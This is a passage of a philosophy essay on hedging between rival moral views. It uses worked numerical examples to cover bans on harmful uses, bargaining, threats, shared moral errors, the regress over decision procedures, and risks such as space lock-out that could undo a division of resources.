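The most direct safeguard is to ban B's share from being used in any way that is abhorrent on view A. Suppose the ban prevents every such use and reduces what B's share achieves by 20 per cent. The sixty–forty split is then worth 0.6 on view A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 on view B. Its average rises from −0.68 to 0.49, nearly the 0.52 it had when neither share did harm on the other view. Giving everything to A still has a higher average, at 0.6, but achieves nothing if B is correct.

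Tomasik describes a less absolute restriction. In his example, a robotics company trains its machines with an algorithm that works very well but makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the algorithm, but the legislature instead requires the company to convince an ethics committee that it clearly needs the algorithm each time it uses it. This ends most of the suffering and lets the company keep the uses that matter most to it.

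Partial compliance can undo much of the benefit. In the running example, the split is worth nothing on view A if 30 per cent of B's units still go to the banned uses. If *c* were 100, 1.5 per cent would be enough. A ban that people often break is therefore worth least on the views that give the strongest reason to demand one.

Bans can also cause the loss they are meant to prevent. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a broadly liberal society might prohibit the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or threaten social order, much as almost every country now prohibits most recreational drugs. A society could become so anxious about moral error that its meddling destroys the freedom and openness it needs in order to improve.

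If the views share a scale, the decision-maker can compare the two risks. A unit of the disputed use causes a loss of *c* if A is correct, and banning it causes a loss of *k* if B is correct. With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, the ban is better on average when 0.6*c* is greater than 0.4*k*. Since *k* is 0.2, she should favour the ban even if *c* were as low as 0.14. If the ban would instead remove 90 per cent of B's value, making *k* 0.9, she should favour it only if *c* were above 0.6.

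### Who should pay

B's representative might ask for compensation for giving up the harmful uses. In the running example, 50 units without those uses are worth as much on view B as 40 units with them, so A's representative could give B's representative 10 units in exchange. This would leave B no worse off and raise the value on view A from −1.4 to 0.5.

That is the lowest price B's representative would accept. A's representative would pay far more, because even ending up with no units at all is better on view A than −1.4. Where the price settles depends on what happens if they can't agree:

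| If there is no agreement | Bargaining rule | Units to A / B | Value on A | Value on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses anything | Nash, weighted by credence | 60 / 40 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Each view spends its own share | Lloyd's midpoint rule | 11 / 89 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Each view spends its own share | Nash | 0 / 100 | 0 | 0.80 |

B observes the ban in every row, and the credences are always 0.6 and 0.4. When the fallback is a proportional split, the less likely view gets most or all of the resources because the uses it favours are so bad on the other view. This is a serious problem for theories that start from proportional shares. Without a cleaner alternative for B, there would be no deal, and the decision-maker would get −1.4.

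Lloyd's comparison with a market explains why. In one illustration, you know something embarrassing about another person, and the law allows you to gossip about it. If they want you to keep quiet, they have to pay you to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Likewise, each agent owns its units and may use them however it likes, even when other agents care how it uses them. A's agent therefore has no right to stop B's agent and has to buy its restraint.

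If A instead had a right not to be harmed, B's agent would need permission from A's agent for the harmful uses. B's agent would give up at most 8 of its 40 units for that permission, since the cleaner uses are worth 32 to it. A's agent would want more than 33 of the 40 before it tolerated harmful uses of the rest, so they wouldn't reach a deal, and B's agent would switch to the cleaner uses without getting anything in return. The comparison is in units of resources, so it doesn't require a common moral scale.

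The first row of the table has a similar effect, since a fallback in which nobody uses anything gives each view a veto. But giving every view a veto is dangerous. If a view with a credence of 0.001 holds that all settlement is monstrous, its veto could force enormous concessions or keep the universe empty, which would lose nearly everything on most linear views. Averaging has the same weakness if the harm is large enough. If *c* is 1,000 on that view, each unit the settlers use has an expected harm of 1, more than the 0.6 it could gain for A. A veto over particular uses, where good substitutes exist, is easier to defend than a veto over whether others may use resources at all.

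Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a related problem, in which an option nobody wants changes the outcome. Abdullah allocates grants and is torn between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The four applications have these values:

| Application | All sentient animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
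| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mainly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are no better than any other application on either theory, so they shouldn't affect the decision. But suppose the theories have equal credence and the fallback is the worst available outcome on each theory. Adding the rat experiments then changes the Nash solution from funding disease eradication to funding cash transfers, because the representative for animals now has much more to lose if there is no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest ignoring such options when setting the fallback. That would help Abdullah but not A in the running example, since B's harmful uses are the best ones on view B.

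Real people may also refuse to name a price. Tomasik points out that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. An environmentalist might therefore refuse to allow settlement of the Milky Way in exchange for any number of other galaxies, but agree to it in exchange for a binding promise to preserve Earth.

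### Putting distance between rivals

Separation works when the objection is to having something nearby. People who dislike noisy neighbours can move, and a community that wants to live among untouched forests needs only the forests around it. But on a view that counts all suffering equally, suffering in a distant galaxy is just as bad, so distance doesn't reduce *c*. It may even raise *c* by making cruelty harder to detect.

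Tomasik thinks agreement would be easiest before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could divide the territory, or agree on one mixture of projects and send it everywhere. If everyone spread the same mixture, nobody would gain by racing to seize extra territory.

The agreement would be difficult to enforce later. A message to the centre of the local supercluster of galaxies and back could take 110 million years. The factions could send inspectors, but the inhabitants of a distant galaxy might destroy them and hide the evidence. Tomasik suggests that keeping supporters of every faction in each galaxy might work better, because they could hold one another in check. But this would bring back the risk of fighting that comes with not separating them. Even a fair agreement might not last, since the beings who inherit it would have to preserve its aims for billions of years.

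### Threats

If people can get concessions for holding back, they have a reason to adopt plans that others will make concessions to stop. A threat is a more extreme case, because the person making it may want the harm only as a way of getting something else.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for purposes he considers worthless. If he gives in, he loses the resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed. Trade is different because Bob can refuse an offer and be no worse off than if nobody had made it.

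A faction can bargain hard without making a threat. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants to maximize paperclips and another that wants to maximize staples. The staple makers discover that they can fit paperclips inside their staples, and offer to do so in exchange for a larger share of the resources. If the paperclip makers decline, they are no worse off than if the staple makers had never thought of it.

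A few threats could outweigh the gains from a lot of trade. Suppose a trade raises the value achieved on view A from 50 to 75 per cent of what is possible, and each 1 per cent of all resources that others spend on carrying out threats lowers it by 5 percentage points. Spending 5 per cent of resources this way would wipe out the gain. If each 1 per cent lowered the value by 100 points instead, a quarter of 1 per cent would be enough. A high figure is plausible because someone who wants to put pressure on A's supporters will choose whatever is worst on view A, whereas ordinary rivals do harm only as a side effect of pursuing something else.

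Moorhouse and MacAskill consider which views could still reach a mostly-great future through trade if people spent a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats:

| Kind of view | Prospect of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| Low ceiling, bad things subtracted first and not weighted heavily | Likely |
| Low ceiling, bad things subtracted first but weighted heavily | Unlikely |
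| Low ceiling, good and bad things counted separately | Unlikely, with a total value of zero at best |
| No ceiling, bad things not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless rival views can share resources |
| No ceiling, bad things weighted heavily | Unlikely |

Preventing threats would improve the prospects on most of these views, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent them, even at considerable sacrifice. Threats can also do damage without being carried out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

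One response is to refuse all demands, so that nobody gains by making them. But this deters only people who believe the refusal and would rather not waste resources on pointless harm. If a threat is carried out anyway, the victims suffer the harm they hoped to prevent. There is little public research on better responses, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied it closely.

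A decision-maker who is bargaining only with herself can stipulate that her imagined representatives never threaten one another, and can choose a fallback in which none of them does any harm. Rival groups with real power can't, so they would need laws that everyone was willing to accept and nobody could later overturn. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't confident that any legal system with such laws could reliably prevent threats.

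## Which errors a hedge leaves uncovered

A sixty–forty split between A and B protects against the mistake of backing only one view when the other is correct. It can fail in other ways, even if neither view counts the other's share as harmful and nobody makes threats. The correct view may be neither A nor B, or both may rest on the same error. Splitting may be the wrong response to moral uncertainty, and people who gain power later may undo the split.

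### The correct view may be missing

The decision-maker has so far been certain that either A or B is correct. Suppose she now assigns a probability of 0.3 to a view she hasn't considered, on which both of her projects are worthless. Her credence falls to 0.42 in A and 0.28 in B. The expected value of the sixty–forty split, as a fraction of what was possible, falls from 0.52 to 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.364, and the expected value of giving everything to A falls from 0.6 to 0.42. The split also loses its guaranteed minimum of 0.4, because it now has a 30 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

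No division between A and B can fix this. She could instead hold some units in reserve and allocate them after further inquiry. If inquiry finds the right use for a reserved unit, that unit is worth 1, whichever view is correct. If nothing is lost by waiting, a reserve taken from both shares in proportion raises the average when inquiry has more than a 36.4 per cent chance of finding the right use. The chance must exceed 28 per cent if the units come only from B's share, and 42 per cent if they come only from A's. If a fifth of the reserve would be wasted during the delay, the 36.4 per cent threshold rises to 45.5 per cent.

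The reserve has to stay available for A and B as well. If she set it aside only for views nobody had thought of yet, it would have at most a 30 per cent chance of being useful. Taking it from both shares would then lower the average even if the inquiry were perfect.

The 0.3 figure is only an illustration, but there are reasons to expect gaps in any list of moral views. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there are objective moral facts, the correct view would probably seem weird, even alien, to most people. If there are none, a list can still be too coarse. Two classical utilitarians may disagree about which experiences are best and which sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. A civilisation could give utilitarianism 60 units and still fail to produce what either of them would want after reflection.

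Finding the missing view might not be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining a distant moral conclusion to people today with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The 36.4 per cent therefore has to be the chance that people both find the right use and act on it.

Postponement is the most useful of the four protections when the correct moral view is missing from those considered, and holding some resources in reserve is a partial form of it. Keeping many communities also helps, since one of them may develop the missing view and have the resources to act on it. A moral parliament could seat 30 delegates for "none of the above", but nobody could say how they should vote, beyond voting to keep options open. Dividing all resources among the known views doesn't protect against this error.

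### All the views may share an error

A longer list of views is less useful if the views tend to be wrong together. Suppose ten communities each have a 10 per cent chance of holding the correct view. If their chances are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them is right. Suppose instead that they all rely on an assumption that has an even chance of being false, and that their chances are otherwise independent. Each community has a 20 per cent chance of being right if the assumption is true and none if it is false, so each still has a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one is right falls to 45 per cent, and adding more communities that share the assumption cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

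Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues partly from history that a whole society can be badly wrong without knowing it. Almost every past society seems to have had terrible moral blind spots, and many of its members sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right.

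The other reason is that there are many ways to go wrong. If someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 independent practices is not a moral catastrophe, she should be only about 46 per cent confident (0.95<sup>15</sup>) that none of them is. Williams thinks the real list of possible errors is much longer. Some of them are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, so caution about one can increase the risk of the other.

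Williams's argument requires the 15 judgements to be independent, and hedging requires similar independence among the views it covers. But rival moral theories often share factual assumptions. In one of Williams's examples, each human brain might contain two minds, one that gives the orders and another that is bored, frustrated and unable to object. If so, there might be 300 million slaves in America whom nobody has noticed. A utilitarian and a Kantian would both have missed them, so dividing resources between the two theories would not have helped.

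Agreement between moral views is also weaker evidence than it looks. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the American government and after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may diverge with more of it, just as two people who set out from the same spot must still be close after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

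This suggests that a hedge should favour views that people reached by different routes, rather than several versions of one tradition. Many communities can provide such views, but only if they don't all learn from the same schools, media and AI advisers. Splitting resources among existing views, or representing them in a moral parliament, can't remove an error they all share, but postponing the decision can if people use the time to look for the error.

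Williams doubts that societies can deal with unknown errors by insuring against them one at a time. They should instead prepare to recognise a moral catastrophe and change course, since ending any such catastrophe would require both. That means investing heavily in moral and scientific inquiry, saving resources for "moral emergencies" much as countries stockpile supplies in case of war, and avoiding choices that are expensive to reverse. Many American towns, for example, would have to be almost entirely rebuilt if people discovered a reason to abolish private cars.

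These preparations also have moral drawbacks. Williams suggests considering more austere lifestyles, less privacy, and less medical spending on the elderly and dying if this would speed up progress, but concedes that we might later need to reverse these measures. Doing as little as possible wouldn't be safe either, because some catastrophes are failures to help.

### The hedging procedure may be wrong

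The choice of procedure can matter more than the credences. Suppose Plant's donor, who was torn between reducing extinction risk and relieving poverty, had only 1 per cent credence in the view that favours preventing extinction. Bargaining would give that view 1 per cent of her money. Plant notes that maximising expected choiceworthiness would still give it everything, so 99 per cent of the donor's money depends on which procedure is right.

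The best procedure also depends on what people want it to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish giving everyone what they want from combining everyone's best guesses about what is right. If 101 people vote on whether A or B is correct, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Giving all the resources to the winning view would therefore very likely give them all to the correct one, while dividing them in proportion to the votes would give the correct view only about 60 per cent on average. But if the voters all learned their views from the same source, the majority might be no more reliable than one person.

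A decision-maker who is unsure which procedure to use seems to need another rule for dealing with that uncertainty, and she may be unsure about that rule too. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* sets out the problem for an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. If rules apply to people only when they believe them, and this reasoner has some doubt about the rules at every level, she never reaches one that permits her to do anything. Tarsney thinks this conclusion is unacceptable, so at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe it.

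Some philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, think that the correct moral principles themselves apply in this way. If eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for someone, she should eat it even if she has compelling arguments that it is seriously wrong. On this position, a civilisation should follow the correct moral view and needs no special rule for moral uncertainty. That ends the regress, but it gives no practical help to people who can't tell which view is correct.

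The regress may also settle down by itself. Suppose two rules give a plan scores of 60 and 100. At the next level, one rule gives the midpoint, 80, while a more cautious one gives 70, a quarter of the way up from the lower score. Applying the same two rules again gives 75 and 72.5, and the scores converge on about 73.3. Tarsney accepts that results like this hold under strong assumptions, including that every rule gives scores on a shared scale and that each score falls strictly between those from the level below. My Favourite Theory breaks the second condition because it uses one theory's score unchanged.

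The worst-case rule also breaks it. Suppose the decision-maker has 99 per cent credence in averaging and 1 per cent in the worst-case rule at every level, and that averaging starts with a score of 100 and the worst-case rule with 60. Averaging gives 99.6 at the next level, then about 99.2, and keeps falling towards 60, while the worst-case score stays at 60. A rule she almost entirely rejects would therefore determine the final score, which is a form of fanaticism about procedures.

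Andrew Sepielli, whose work Tarsney discusses, distinguishes doubts that people feel while deciding from doubts they would admit if asked. A guitarist may not be certain enough of the strings to bet her life on them, but she can still play a chord without hesitating. Similarly, a decision-maker may stop noticing doubts after a few levels and so be able to act. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people can act, but not why it is reasonable to ignore the remaining doubt.

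Tarsney proposes stopping the regress one level above morality. People should respond to their uncertainty about what they have moral and other reasons to do, but the rule for responding applies even if they doubt it. Tarsney calls this rule the enkratic principle and, to make it definite, assumes it requires maximising expected choiceworthiness. With two linear views, the decision-maker should then give A all 100 units, even if she has good arguments for proportional shares. A different version of the principle could support a split, so stopping the regress doesn't by itself determine which hedge is right.

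If averaging is the correct procedure, using a sixty–forty split instead loses a modest amount when neither view counts the other's share as harmful, but it can be worse than using nothing when one of them does.

Splitting and the moral parliament are both procedures, and neither protects against the possibility that it is the wrong one. A decision-maker who averages the budgets from several procedures, as Rethink Priorities' fund does, still has to decide how much weight to give each. In a Forethought essay, Torges makes a similar point about combining different ways of reflecting on one's values, calling the choice of rule "one more level of the same problem". Separate communities avoid some of this difficulty because each can use its own procedure without persuading the others. Postponement gives people time to find a better procedure, but they still need a rule for when to stop looking.

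### The hedge may not last

Even a well-designed division helps only while people respect it. If a few people gain control, perhaps none of them will hold the correct view, as the model of powerholders implied. Torges's *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), another Forethought essay, raises the possibility that sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group such control.

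In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Forethought, 2026), Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse consider two ways the first country or company to expand into space might exclude its rivals. In a "soft lock-out", it occupies useful orbits and the best sites on the Moon, which they estimate would add only about 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar programme. In a "hard lock-out", it uses interceptors in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets during launch. A system to attempt this might cost $150 billion to $390 billion, which the United States could afford.

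Rivals could launch many rockets at once, attack the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues estimate about an 85 per cent chance that early growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5 per cent chance that it allows complete domination. If whoever dominated used everything for purposes that are worthless on both A and B, a 5 per cent risk of domination would lower the sixty–forty split's average only from 52 units to 49.4. But it would remove the guarantee of at least 40 units, which was the split's main attraction for someone averse to moral risk.

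Shares can also change without force. If the resources of A's supporters grow by 1 per cent a year and those of B's by 2 per cent, B's supporters will overtake A's after about 41 years, and A's will have only 17 per cent of the total after 200. Patient savers may be altruists, but Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people can be moral, extremely patient and completely misguided. If nobody enforces property rights in space, whoever expands fastest may gain the advantage. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes how such a race could waste resources and favour "locust" values, whose holders want only to acquire and consume.

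Owning a share is also of little use if other people can decide what its owner may do with it. Suppose B's supporters keep their 40 units, but a majority bans the goods they value most, and the next best use is worth a tenth as much. The value they get falls from 40 to 4, even if the majority barely cares about the ban. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that voters may support such a ban mainly to show loyalty to their social group. A parliament that allows trades across issues gives B's supporters a chance to prevent this, but simple majority rule doesn't.

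The timing of a bargain also matters, because people may be harder to satisfy once they are rich, as Moorhouse and MacAskill warned. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 units. Ann wants ordinary comforts, which are worth 50 to her and take almost none of the units, and she values each additional unit at 1. Ben values every unit at 1. If they bargain while Ann is poor and would get nothing without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution gives her 25 units and Ben 75. If they wait until she is rich enough to have those comforts anyway, she has less to gain from a deal, so she holds out for more and they get 50 units each.

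Postponing decisions is the best protection against leaving out a moral view, but it can make a later compromise worse, and it gives anyone seeking power more time to take it. A ban on early claims in space could block one route to domination, but only if someone can enforce it. Spreading power among many communities is a more direct safeguard, if none can shut the others out. People might also agree on shares early, before anyone is rich, and decide later how to use them.

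Making such an agreement permanent would protect it from a future ruler, but it would also prevent people from correcting it if they discovered that it was wrong. In 1861, in an attempt to hold the country together, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery if enough states had ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have rejected it because they might be mistaken. Williams prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. If a division of resources expired this way, later generations could correct a mistake, but a majority would also have regular opportunities to take back the minority's share.
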